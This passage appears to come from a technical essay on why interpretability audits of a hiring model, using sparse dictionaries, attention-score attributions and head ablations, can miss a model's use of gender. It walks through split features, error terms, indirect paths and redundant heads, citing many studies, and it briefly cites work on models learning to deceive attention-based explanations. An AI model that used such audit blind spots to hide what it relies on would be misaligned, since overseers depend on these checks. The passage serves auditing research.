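Pronouns are common in any large collection of text, so a dictionary for the hiring model would probably have features for them. It is more likely to lack a feature for inferred gender. The model might have a direction for "probably a woman, judging by her hobbies" that is active in very few of the texts used to train the dictionary. An auditor who searched the labels for gender would find only the pronoun features, whose terms at the word "netball" would be zero. The vector at "netball" would still include the missing direction. The dictionary would approximate that direction with features it does have, such as "sport" or "school activities", and leave the rest in the error term, so gender's contribution to the score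 would be split among those features' terms and the error term.

### Gender split over many features

A dictionary can also replace one general feature with several narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. If gender split into "she", "Ms" and "women's sports", an auditor who checked only the "she" feature would miss gender in an application that says "Ms".

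Sometimes the dictionary keeps the general feature, but the feature doesn't fire everywhere it applies. *A is for Absorption* (2024) shows this in a toy dataset where a specific feature occurs only when a general one is also present. After training, the dictionary's general feature no longer fired when the specific one was present. The specific feature's direction had become the sum of both directions, so the dictionary needed one active feature instead of two. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S, which might fire on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. In the hiring model, a "female person" feature could fire on "her" and "Ms" but not on "netball", because the netball feature's direction already includes gender. The gender term at "netball" would then be zero even if gender raised the word's score.

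When several fragments are active at the same token, their contributions add up. Suppose 20 features at "She" each partly encode the fact that the applicant is a woman, and each adds 0.1 to the attention score. An auditor who listed only terms above 0.5 would miss all of them, but together they add 2.0. The ratio of the attention weight on "She" to the weight on another token is e raised to the difference between their scores, so adding 0.1 to the score for "She" multiplies this ratio by about 1.1, while adding 2.0 multiplies it by about 7.4. If "She" and "led" were the only tokens the model could attend to and had equal scores without these features, the weight on "She" would rise from 0.50 to 0.88.

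The total is this large because all 20 contributions have the same sign. With random signs, 20 contributions of 0.1 would typically add up to about 0.45 in either direction, changing the odds by a factor of only 1.6. Accidental overlaps between directions may cancel in this way, but fragments of a feature that the head uses can reinforce one another. An auditor should therefore add up all the gender-related terms, keeping their signs, before calling them small.

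Deciding which features are gender-related can take a lot of work. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a classifier, built on the small model Pythia-70M, that learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. It could therefore rely on gender instead of profession. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%. The researchers then identified 67 dictionary features that explained its answers and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. Ablating these 55 lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, near the 50% expected by chance, and raised accuracy on profession to 88.5%. Not all 55 features concerned gender, and the experiment did not measure their contributions to attention scores. But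 an auditor who examined only one feature labelled "female" would have missed most of what the researchers removed.

### Gender in the error term

Five of the nine kinds of term in a query-key attribution include an error term on at least one side. These errors are often sizable. If a dictionary explains 90% of the variance, the length of the typical error is still about √0.1, or 32%, of the original vector's distance from the average vector. A head reads only a small part of the residual stream, and if the error lies mostly in that part, the error terms can make up most of the score.

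Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error is systematic rather than noise. They studied dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and used a linear map to predict each error vector from the original residual-stream vector. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the dictionary. They concluded that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. An input feature such as gender could lie in one of these subspaces. The rest of the error seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, but it still worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size when they replaced the original vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions.

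A very high explained variance can also be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a few extremely large values put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary for such a model can explain 99.96% of the total variance and still leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, because a third of the remaining 0.1% is only about 0.03% of the total. If gender lies outside the dominant direction, an auditor can learn almost nothing from the 99.96% figure about how well the dictionary captures it.

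One dictionary can capture as features some of what another leaves in its error term. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) returns to the biographies task with dictionaries specialised for rare concepts, whose extra features accounted for some of the variance in the general dictionary's errors. Accuracy for whichever group the classifier did worst on, such as male nurses, rose from 76.0% with the general dictionary to 88.5% with the specialised one. Part of this gain may have come from the researchers choosing which features to ablate by their measured effect on gender accuracy instead of by human judgement.

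### A slightly wrong direction

Even a feature with the right label may not point in exactly the right direction. Let g be the direction in which the hiring model represents gender and d the dictionary's gender direction, both of length 1. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, then

g = 0.8 d + 0.6 r

where r is some direction at right angles to d. Suppose the auditor finds that W_K d = 0. The labelled gender feature then contributes nothing on the key side, whatever the query. But W_K g = 0.6 W_K r, which need not be zero. If the dot product of the query with W_K r is 5, gender at strength 1 adds 3 to the dot product of query and key. Raising the cosine similarity to 0.99 reduces this to about 0.7 but does not remove it. An exact zero in the weights is therefore a proof about the direction the auditor tested, and it applies to gender only if that direction is the model's own.

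The dictionary can also get a feature's strength wrong. According to the theoretical analysis in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), dictionaries tend to underestimate features that share their dimensions with many others, and sometimes miss them. Every term in the attribution is proportional to the feature's strength, so if the dictionary gives half the true strength, the term will also be half as large as it should be.

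Standard tests of dictionary quality may not detect a wrong direction. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping the features' directions, or the patterns that activate them, at or near random values. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour. A plausible label and a successful edit are therefore weak evidence that a direction is the one the model uses.

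How much a small mismatch matters also depends on the head. Luger and colleagues' study of an answer-selection head showed that key weights can bring nearly unrelated features close together. For example, the vectors (0.3, 0.95, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.95) have a cosine similarity of only 0.09, but a key matrix that reads just the first coordinate turns both into 0.3, so the head cannot tell them apart. A hiring head could likewise respond to "netball" and "female person" in the same way. An auditor who chose gender-related features by their similarity to the gender direction in the residual stream would leave "netball" out. It is safer to compare features after multiplying them by the head's key and query weights.

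Luger and colleagues found the same kind of grouping on the query side of the answer-selection head. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, picking out content the model has marked as relevant, but they were not fully convinced, because they had examined only a few examples. Not all heads mix features this way. In the head that attends between the two parts of a year, the features with the strongest connections to a year feature were all about years.

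### Size, effect and usefulness

If a model needed its large-weight connections and no others, an auditor could tell from the weights when the model does not use a feature. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this idea in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a model small enough that they could estimate the effect of every connection.

The model has one layer with four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Turner and colleagues trained it on English text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts the MLP's output from its input, and added the prediction error back separately so that the model's output did not change. Then they multiplied the matrices together to get a weight for each direct connection among tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits. This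 turned the original model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Because all these connections run through the same 256 dimensions, training cannot set them independently, and some are large only as a side effect of others.

They scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. It is an estimate of how far the output probabilities would move without the weight, averaged over about 537 million tokens. For a weight w that leads directly to the logit of token j, the formula is

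effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the strength of the weight's source, p_j is the probability the model gives to token j, and E is the average over the text. A weight's helpfulness is the average change in the model's loss when the researchers remove it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. Removing a helpful weight raises the loss, and removing a harmful one lowers it.

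A large weight can have a tiny effect if it leads to a token that is never plausible when its source is active. With s = 1, a weight of 10 towards a token with probability one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.00005, while a weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, about 2,000 times as much.

Turner and colleagues found an interference weight when they studied how the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE by adding "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can therefore only make predictions worse, although other connections usually outweigh it. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, the top two led to "T" and "E", which do follow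 "IN" in words written in capitals. In an audit, a large weight between gender and another feature could also be an interference weight, so it would not by itself show that the model uses gender.

A small weight can belong to a connection that matters, which is more worrying for a claim that the model does not use a feature. One transcoder feature fires strongly only on newlines, mostly in code with repeated declarations, yet its direct weight from the newline token is just one of many weak positive weights. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and its most negative ones from whitespace tokens. Turner and colleagues found that the feature also receives input through attention when the text is code, and that this input is about equally strong at newlines and at other whitespace. The negative weights cancel it at other whitespace, but nothing cancels it at newlines.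 The position weights have little net effect because an opposite contribution through attention almost cancels them. Someone who read the weights in order of size would have thought that the feature tracks position and has little to do with newlines.

A head could respond to gender in the same indirect way. Suppose a "female" feature adds 0.05 to the score of "She", while a "male" feature subtracts 2.0 from the score of "He". An auditor who looked only at the female feature would find almost no effect, even though the head's odds of attending to the pronoun rather than another word are nearly eight times higher for "She" than for "He".

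In an attention score, the effect of a contribution also depends on how much attention the token already receives. If a token has an attention weight of A, removing a contribution c from its score changes that weight to

A e^(−c) / (1 − A (1 − e^(−c)))

A small contribution can move far more attention than a large one, depending on the token's weight. For a token with a weight of 0.5, removing a contribution of 0.1 lowers the weight by 0.025, while for a token with a weight of 0.001, removing a contribution of 2 lowers it by less than 0.001. But Turner and colleagues point out that moving attention between two tokens makes no difference if what the head copies from them has the same effect.

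### What can be pruned, and what the tiny model leaves open

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss on held-out text by about 0.01 nats, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same shares in order of size instead generally raised the loss far more. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, made the model's predictions much worse.

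The weights with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, but those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, most of them only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimated that keeping about 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that preserving 99% would take 13.6%. A modest influence, such as that of gender on a hiring decision, could easily lie among the many weights that each help a little.

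In this model, then, a weight's size alone doesn't show whether the model uses a connection, just as a small singular value can belong to an important term. Size is still some evidence. For a feature that fires on Chinese text, the largest weights led to the tokens that make up Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. Low effectiveness is better evidence of disuse than small size, but only for the texts over which the researchers averaged. Suppose a model makes one hiring decision for every 10,000 tokens it processes, and removing a weight raises the loss by 10 nats on each decision. The average loss rises by only 0.001 nats per token. An auditor of the hiring model should therefore measure effectiveness on job applications, using the margin between Yes and No.

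It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. The tiny model has only one layer, so its attention reads only tokens and positions, and its query-key weights connect those rather than dictionary features. It has no layer normalisation. The researchers did not score the transcoder's error, and they found several transcoder features that respond to unrelated things. They also do not expect their two measures to scale well to the largest models. Their group had earlier found many weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference weights, but had no further evidence.

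### Would better dictionaries help?

A supporter of decomposition could reply that most of these problems come from today's dictionaries, and that larger or better-trained ones will reduce them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer some support in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, arguing that if a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of sparse features, larger dictionaries should recover more of that set, starting with the most common features. General features that disappear through splitting should reappear once the dictionary is large enough.

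They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In dictionaries of about 4,000 features, roughly 70% of the features had a match in all five larger sizes. For hierarchies of places, species and word prefixes, the two largest sizes recovered general and specific features best. Some general features became harder to find at intermediate sizes and then returned. The results are encouraging for an auditor worried about splitting, but they come from embedding models and do not involve attention scores.

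A larger dictionary also needs training data in which the features sometimes occur separately. Peng and colleagues point out that no method can separate two features that always occur together. If the training texts always refer to women as "she" and use "she" only for women, the dictionary has no basis for separate pronoun and gender features. An auditor could add texts in which one occurs without the other, such as letters about women that never use a pronoun.

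Larger dictionaries don't reliably shrink the whole error term either. In middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, Engels and colleagues found that the part of the error they could not predict linearly stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, with the number of active features held fixed. Larger dictionaries also did worst on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that earlier measurements also fit an error with a constant part, whose origin remains unresolved.

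Better training can make features more consistent between training runs. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in a second run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

### Checking the error share and trying other dictionaries

An auditor can measure how much of a head's attention score comes from the error terms. This measurement is more informative than the dictionary's explained variance, because the head may depend on the part of the vector that the dictionary reconstructs badly. It corresponds to the remainder that Lee and colleagues report for their contrastive method. The auditor should report positive and negative error terms separately, since they too can cancel on one application and not on another.

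Repeating the analysis with several dictionaries also helps, though the auditor can't expect to find the same features each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values, and just 30% of the features reappeared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that fail to reappear have little effect individually but reflect low-dimensional structure that recurs from run to run. The auditor should therefore compare the total contribution of all gender-related features across dictionaries, rather than that of one feature.

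Suppose the auditor uses two dictionaries to decompose the difference in score between "She" and "He" in otherwise identical letters, with the same query throughout. The invented figures below show how each dictionary might divide the difference. Each dictionary's bias is the same for both words, so it cancels.

| Key-side part of the difference | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-related features | 0.0 | 0.9 |
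| Other features | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Error term | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Dictionary A leaves 79% of the difference in the error term, and dictionary B assigns most of the same difference to gender. An auditor who used only dictionary A might report that gender contributes nothing. The case for a null result on this head would be much stronger if several dictionaries all gave small gender totals and small error terms. Even then, they might agree only because they all missed the same rare feature, especially if the auditor had trained them on the same kind of text.

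## How a feature can reach the output without appearing in the examined scores

The hiring model can give a woman and a man different answers even if several dictionaries agree, their error terms are small, and no head's examined attention scores respond to gender. The scores don't show what a head copies through W_OV or what later layers do with the copy. An auditor also examines scores only for certain words in certain applications, so gender may affect a score at another word or in another application.

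### Copying gender after attending for another reason

In the earlier example, a head's W_QK responds to pronouns of any gender and its W_OV copies the gender. From the final position, the head gives the pronoun an attention weight of 0.5, whether it is "She" or "He". If the weight were 1, the copied gender would make the margin 2 logits lower for a woman than for a man. At a weight of 0.5, the difference is 0.5 × 2 = 1 logit.

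A query-key attribution for this head lists a large term pairing the pronoun with the interview question, and zeros for gender. As an account of the score, this is correct. To find the copied gender, the auditor has to decompose what the head writes. Let u be the direction in the final residual stream that raises the margin, which is the vector that produces the Yes logit minus the vector that produces the No logit. Ignoring layer normalisation, what the head copies from position j adds this much directly to the margin:

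φ_ij = a_ij uᵀ W_OV x_j

The dictionary that splits the scores can also split x_j here. A gender feature f with strength a_f(j) contributes a_ij a_f(j) uᵀ W_OV d_f. The query enters only through the attention weight, so 50 active features give only 52 terms per position, instead of the 2,704 in a score. An exact zero is also possible, because if W_OV g = 0, the head copies nothing along the gender direction g from any position in any text.

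Real attention heads often select a position by one property and copy another. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each feature separate scores for its influence on attention and on what the head writes. The paper describes a head output that signals that the previous word was an adjective. The head attends to that word because of its position, but the value it copies depends on the word's meaning.

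The heads that Kamath and colleagues traced in the sentences about aunts behave similarly. They attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles, but they copy the particular name, such as "Sally". In a poem, Luger and colleagues saw a head attend from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because of the shared "ee" sound, but the head copied the line break rather than the sound.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) that a model can use a token even when it gives that token little attention.

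### Ranking heads by what they write

When researchers look for the heads behind a behaviour, the difference between what a head reads and what it writes matters. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, studied heads that retrieve a fact from a long text. Their tests hide one informative sentence among 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and ask a question that requires understanding the sentence rather than copying a word from it. In their illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" while the model answers "Yuki". The head with an attention weight of 0.30 adds almost nothing to the logit for "Yuki", while the head with a weight of 0.08 adds 1.3.

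Logit-contribution scoring (LOCOS) computes φ with the direction of the correct answer in place of u. It adds up the contributions from the hidden sentence and subtracts the average contribution from a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. This removes heads that promote the answer wherever they attend. Each head's score is the average of this difference over many questions that the model answers correctly.

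Gema and colleagues tested the ranking by ablating the top heads, replacing each head's query with its average over 50 trials. They then scored how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones on 800 other trials, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before ablation and 0.000 after the top 50 LOCOS heads were ablated. For comparison, they used an established ranking that rewards heads whose most-attended token is the one the model then produces. Ablating the top 50 heads from that ranking lowered the score to 0.292. With five heads ablated, the scores were 0.321 for LOCOS and 0.406 for the established ranking. Ablating random heads made little difference.

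Measuring what heads write explains only part of this gap. When the researchers kept the subtraction but used attention weights instead of φ, ablating 50 heads left Qwen3-8B at 0.148, about halfway between the other two results. LOCOS was again clearly ahead in Qwen3-32B, at 0.077 against 0.346 for the attention version. The two versions performed similarly on two of the six models, and in Gemma-3-27B the attention version found the more damaging heads, with a match score of 0.118 after 20 ablations against 0.369 for LOCOS. Measuring what heads write made the ranking more reliable across models, but attention weights were still informative.

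LOCOS picks heads that raise the correct answer's logit, so removing them is bound to lower it, which could make the test circular. As a control, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which also contribute strongly to the correct answer but mostly from outside the hidden sentence. Performance stayed close to the baseline. Ablating the top LOCOS heads also left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts largely intact, so those heads were not important for every task.

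For the hiring model, an auditor would compute φ using u and compare "She" with "He" in otherwise identical letters. A large φ for "She" on its own would show that the pronoun matters, but perhaps for a reason other than gender, such as the head copying something about sentence structure. In the example above, φ might be −0.5 for "She" and +0.5 for "He", and the effect of gender is the difference, 1.

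Even a zero difference would not show that the model ignores gender, because LOCOS measures only what a head writes directly towards the logits. If a head copies gender along a direction orthogonal to u, its φ is unaffected, but a later layer can read that direction and change the margin. Gema and colleagues suggest that measuring only direct writing could bias LOCOS towards late layers, although other checks on some of the models also pointed to late layers. The ablations confirm that the ranking finds heads that matter for retrieval, but they do not separate the effect of values from that of scores, because they also replaced queries, which changes both where a head attends and what it writes.

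### The direct path and MLP layers

Once gender is in the residual stream at the final position, it can reach the margin without further attention. On the direct path, the stream carries it unchanged to the last layer, where it affects the margin if its direction has a nonzero dot product with u. MLP layers along the way can also take gender as input and compute something else from it. Kamath and colleagues write the influence of a feature in one layer on a feature in the next as the sum of an attention part, an MLP part and a residual-stream part. Query-key attributions explain only the attention weights within the attention part.

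An MLP can make gender matter even when the direct path contributes nothing. Suppose that a head has copied gender to the final position along a direction at right angles to u, with g = 1 for a woman and g = −1 for a man. Let e be 1 if the post is in engineering and 0 if it is not. One MLP neuron there computes

max(0, g + e − 1)

and its output weight lowers the margin by 0.8 for each unit of activation. The neuron has an activation of 1 for a woman applying for an engineering post and 0 for everyone else. Women who apply for engineering posts therefore lose 0.8 logits, although gender has changed no attention score and no head has written gender towards the margin. An auditor who tested only applications for nursing posts would find nothing in the neuron either.

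An MLP layer can also turn gender into a different feature before a head reads it. At the position of "She", for example, an MLP might turn the applicant's gender into a feature that the dictionary labels "junior candidate". If a later head attends to this feature, the head's attribution contains a large term for "junior candidate" and no term for gender. To find the connection to the pronoun, the auditor would have to trace the feature behind every large term back to its source.

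Some evidence suggests that MLP layers matter more than attention for gender bias. *BiasEdit* (2025) traced gender bias in GPT-2 medium on sentences from the stereotype dataset StereoSet. In the first six layers, the MLPs contributed much more to the bias than the attention layers, with a peak at layer 5. GPT-2 medium is small and old, and completing a stereotyped sentence differs from judging a job application. But if the hiring model works the same way, an audit of attention scores would miss the layers that contribute more to the bias. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) looks for demographic bias only in MLP layers, in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and leaves attention heads to separate work.

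Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace contributions through both attention heads and MLPs with a method called UNPACK, which works backwards from the output logit. Each head and MLP that contributed to the logit receives credit. The method divides a head's credit among the positions it attended to, and then among the earlier components whose output at those positions raised or lowered the attention score. It divides an MLP's credit among its neurons, and then among the components that supplied their inputs. This continues until all the credit has reached the input tokens. The calculation uses a single run of the model.

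Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Alice". UNPACK gave the most credit to the correct name on 97 of 100 prompts. It also recovered all three connections between groups of heads that earlier experiments had identified for this task.

UNPACK is better at finding routes than at ruling them out, because how it divides credit depends on convention. One version traces credit only through keys, and another gives queries, keys and values a third each. After the first step backwards, the standard version divides a head's credit by attention weight alone, regardless of what the head copied. A token can also lose its credit while still having an important effect. In the prompts about Alice and Bob, the second "Bob" loses its credit for promoting its own name, although the repetition of "Bob"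 triggers the heads that steer the model away from that name. Low credit for "She" therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the pronoun's effect.

### Gender written onto an unrelated word

An auditor who chooses which positions to examine by the words at them can miss features that earlier heads have written there. For example, one head attended from "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". In a query-key attribution for this pair, the largest term combined an Ivory Coast feature on the query side with a Zambia feature on the key side. An earlier head had written the Zambia feature at "a".

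Luger and colleagues found that earlier head by ranking all the model's heads on how strongly they attended from "a" to the name of the Zambian nonprofit, the only earlier token related to Zambia. This head wrote the same Zambia features that the later head read. Elhage and colleagues named this K-composition in their 2021 framework because the later head reads the earlier head's output through its own keys.

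Attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08 when "Zambia" replaced "Ivory Coast" in the text, and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital. Both results support this explanation. But the median weight with the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so a typical replacement would also have caused most of the fall. The best evidence that a match with Zambia suppresses attention is therefore the smaller gap between 0.27 and 0.08. The researchers say they only partly understand this head.

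The decomposition worked in this case, because it listed the Zambia feature at "a" once someone examined that position. An auditor looking for gender that an earlier head has copied to a comma therefore has to compute the gender terms at every position. The next step is to identify the features that components write into tokens and that cause a later head to attend to those tokens. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for doing this.

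Even a search of every position misses composition through values. Suppose that an earlier head gives "She" a weight of 0.5 when it reads from "team", and copies the applicant's gender there. A later head attends from the final position to "team" with a weight of 0.4, because the word is about leadership. If the two heads would change the margin by 5 logits with all their attention on these words, the actual effect is

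0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1 logit

Neither head's scores depend on gender, so every gender term in both query-key attributions is zero. φ for the later head shows an effect from the word "team", and splitting the vector at "team" into features shows that this effect comes from gender. An auditor who attributed φ only to words would conclude that the model was using information about a team.

Longer chains are harder to list because the number of possible routes grows with each layer. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a contribution can pass through one of 12 heads or skip attention, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes before counting positions and MLPs. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a dictionary at every layer and tracing features only from one layer to the next. Each step then involves at most one head in sequence, although several heads may act in parallel. With this method,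 however, contributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so a route traced on one input may not hold on another.

### Drawing attention away from another word

The softmax makes positions compete for attention, so the gender encoded at one word can change how much a head copies from another. Suppose a head attends from the final position to "led" and to the pronoun. "Led" has a score of 1. Any pronoun gets a contribution of 1, and gender adds 1 for a woman or subtracts 1 for a man, so "She" has a score of 2 and "He" a score of 0. Copying from "led" would add 2 logits to the margin at full attention, and copying from the pronoun adds nothing.

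| | Score of "led" | Score of pronoun | Weight on "led" | Added to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Man | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

The woman's margin is 0.92 lower. If the auditor decomposes the attention score of "led" to explain the head's response to leadership, the terms are identical for both applicants. If the auditor decomposes only what the head writes from the pronoun, the result is zero. Both checks miss the gender term because it is in the pronoun's attention score, and the head copies nothing useful from the pronoun.

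A short formula identifies the scores that matter. Let m_j = uᵀ W_OV x_j be the effect on the margin if the head attended only to position j. If a feature raises the score at position j by a small amount δ, the head's contribution to the margin changes by about

δ a_ij (m_j − Σ_k a_ik m_k)

The expression in brackets compares the word with the average of what the head is copying. A gender term has little effect if the word gets little attention, or if the head would have copied something equivalent from elsewhere. In the table, the pronoun's m is 0. Halfway between the two applicants, both weights are 0.5 and the average is 1. Using these values, raising the pronoun's score by 2 changes the margin by about 2 × 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −1, close to the exact figure of −0.92.

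Friedman and colleagues found this kind of competition in GPT-2 small. They trained sparse dictionaries on the outputs of individual heads and looked for pairs of query and key features that activate each output feature. Then they searched for distractors, key features that attract more attention than the intended one and lower the output feature's activation. One output feature fires at "com" when "://" appears earlier, so it seems to mark web addresses. The word "twitter" has a higher attention score from "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), but a lower value score (−0.007 against 0.119). If "twitter" is in the text, it takes attention from "://" and the output feature's activation stays low.

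Distractors appeared in 5–25% of the texts that matched a feature's usual pattern, and the feature was weaker in those texts on average. To check that the distractors were responsible, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text. The output feature weakened further with each added copy. This check covered only the first attention layer, and the search considered only the strongest pair of features for each output, so the 5–25% range is a rough estimate of how common distractors are. Repetition matters for reference letters, which may contain "she" or "her" a dozen times, because a gender term too small to matter at one pronoun could take a noticeable share of attention across twelve.

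A further check is to compare a head's whole row of attention weights between paired applications and multiply each change in weight by that position's m.

### Using the absence of a feature

A model can also respond to a feature's absence. Suppose an MLP neuron adds 1 to the margin because of its bias, and a "female person" feature switches the neuron off. On a man's application, the feature has a strength of zero, so every term that contains it is zero, and the decomposition attributes the whole contribution to the bias. If the auditor sampled only men's applications, no list of terms would include gender, even though the men benefit from the absence of the "female person" feature.

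*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls encoded absences in image models. Under its definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. A network needs only a negative weight from the concept and a source of positive activation when the concept is missing to do this.

One simple test used a small network trained to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" had a negative connection from green and a positive one from red and blue. On an image without green, a standard attribution for this output highlighted only the red and blue pixels, which were irrelevant to the task. On an image with a green pixel, the same attribution gave that pixel a negative contribution.

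They then looked for encoded absences in models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each channel in a model's final layers, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch from another image into a corner. In VGG19, random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen because they activated the channel least lowered it to 0.94. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The evidence from a vision transformer was weaker, because random patches alone accounted for 0.04 of a total drop of 0.10. Parts of dogs from similar breeds suppressed some channels that responded to one breed.

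Their experiment with skin lesions is closest to an audit. In the training images, every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant lesion did. One model had no correction. A second received a penalty during training whenever the patch contributed to a "benign" output, and a third also received a penalty when the patch counted against a "malignant" output. For each model, the table gives the share of attribution that fell inside the patches, measured on validation images with the same bias as the training data, and the accuracy on malignant lesions.

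| Correction during training | Attribution inside the patch | Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch | Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Patch's presence | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Patch's presence and absence | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

After the correction for presence, the model recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. The correction had lowered the attribution from 0.40 to 0.08, which might have persuaded an auditor that the model now ignored the patch. The third model probably also used the patch to some extent, since adding one halved its accuracy on malignant lesions. Hesse and colleagues regard this model as largely free of the bias because its average accuracy on images without patches matched that of a model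 trained on unbiased data.

Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work, but the web-address feature in GPT-2 small is a related case. The feature is active partly because "twitter" is missing from the text, but an attribution on an ordinary web address contains no term for "twitter". In attention heads, an auditor can look for such effects in the feature weights, which do not depend on the text. For the rest of the network, the auditor also has to decompose applications in which the feature occurs. If a letter never mentions the applicant's gender, the auditor can add "She" to one copy and "He" to another, and decompose all three versions.

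## Features handled by several heads together

If an auditor removes the hiring model's heads one at a time and no decision changes, the heads may still together determine how gender affects the decision. Many heads may each have an effect too small to change a decision alone, two heads may each be sufficient without the other, or a later head may compensate when an earlier one is removed.

### Many heads that each contribute a little

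Suppose that 40 heads each copy information about gender, and that each makes a woman's margin 0.03 logits lower than a man's. An auditor who treats differences below 0.05 as negligible would clear all 40. Together they lower the woman's margin by 1.2 logits, enough to turn a margin of 0.5 into −0.7. As with the fragments of a split feature, the auditor should add up the differences before applying any threshold.

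Spreading information across heads may help a model. Each head compares queries with keys in few dimensions, so relations between tokens interfere with one another when a single head handles too many of them. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives mathematical constructions that reduce this interference by dividing the relations among heads. These constructions show that spreading can help, but not that trained language models spread any particular feature.

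### Two heads that can each do the job

Suppose that heads A and B both copy gender to the final position. For a woman, each head writes one unit along the same direction, and for a man neither writes anything. Let t be the total. Two MLP neurons read it and together lower the margin by

max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1)

This is 0 when t is 0, and 1 when t is either 1 or 2. One head is enough for the full effect, and a second adds nothing. If the rest of the application contributes 0.4, the woman's margin is:

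| | Head B intact | Head B removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head A intact | −0.6 (No) | −0.6 (No) |
| Head A removed | −0.6 (No) | 0.4 (Yes) |

A man's margin is 0.4 in all four cells, so gender costs the woman her interview. Yet removing either head alone changes nothing.

An attribution based on slopes would also miss this. At t = 2, a small change in either head's output doesn't change the margin, so both heads score zero. Averaging each head's effect over the possible orders of removal gives a better answer. Removing A first has an effect of 0 and removing it after B has an effect of 1, so A's average is 0.5, as is B's. But this requires testing the heads in combination, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Testing every pair might not be enough, because if three heads could each handle the feature alone, removing any two of them would have no effect.

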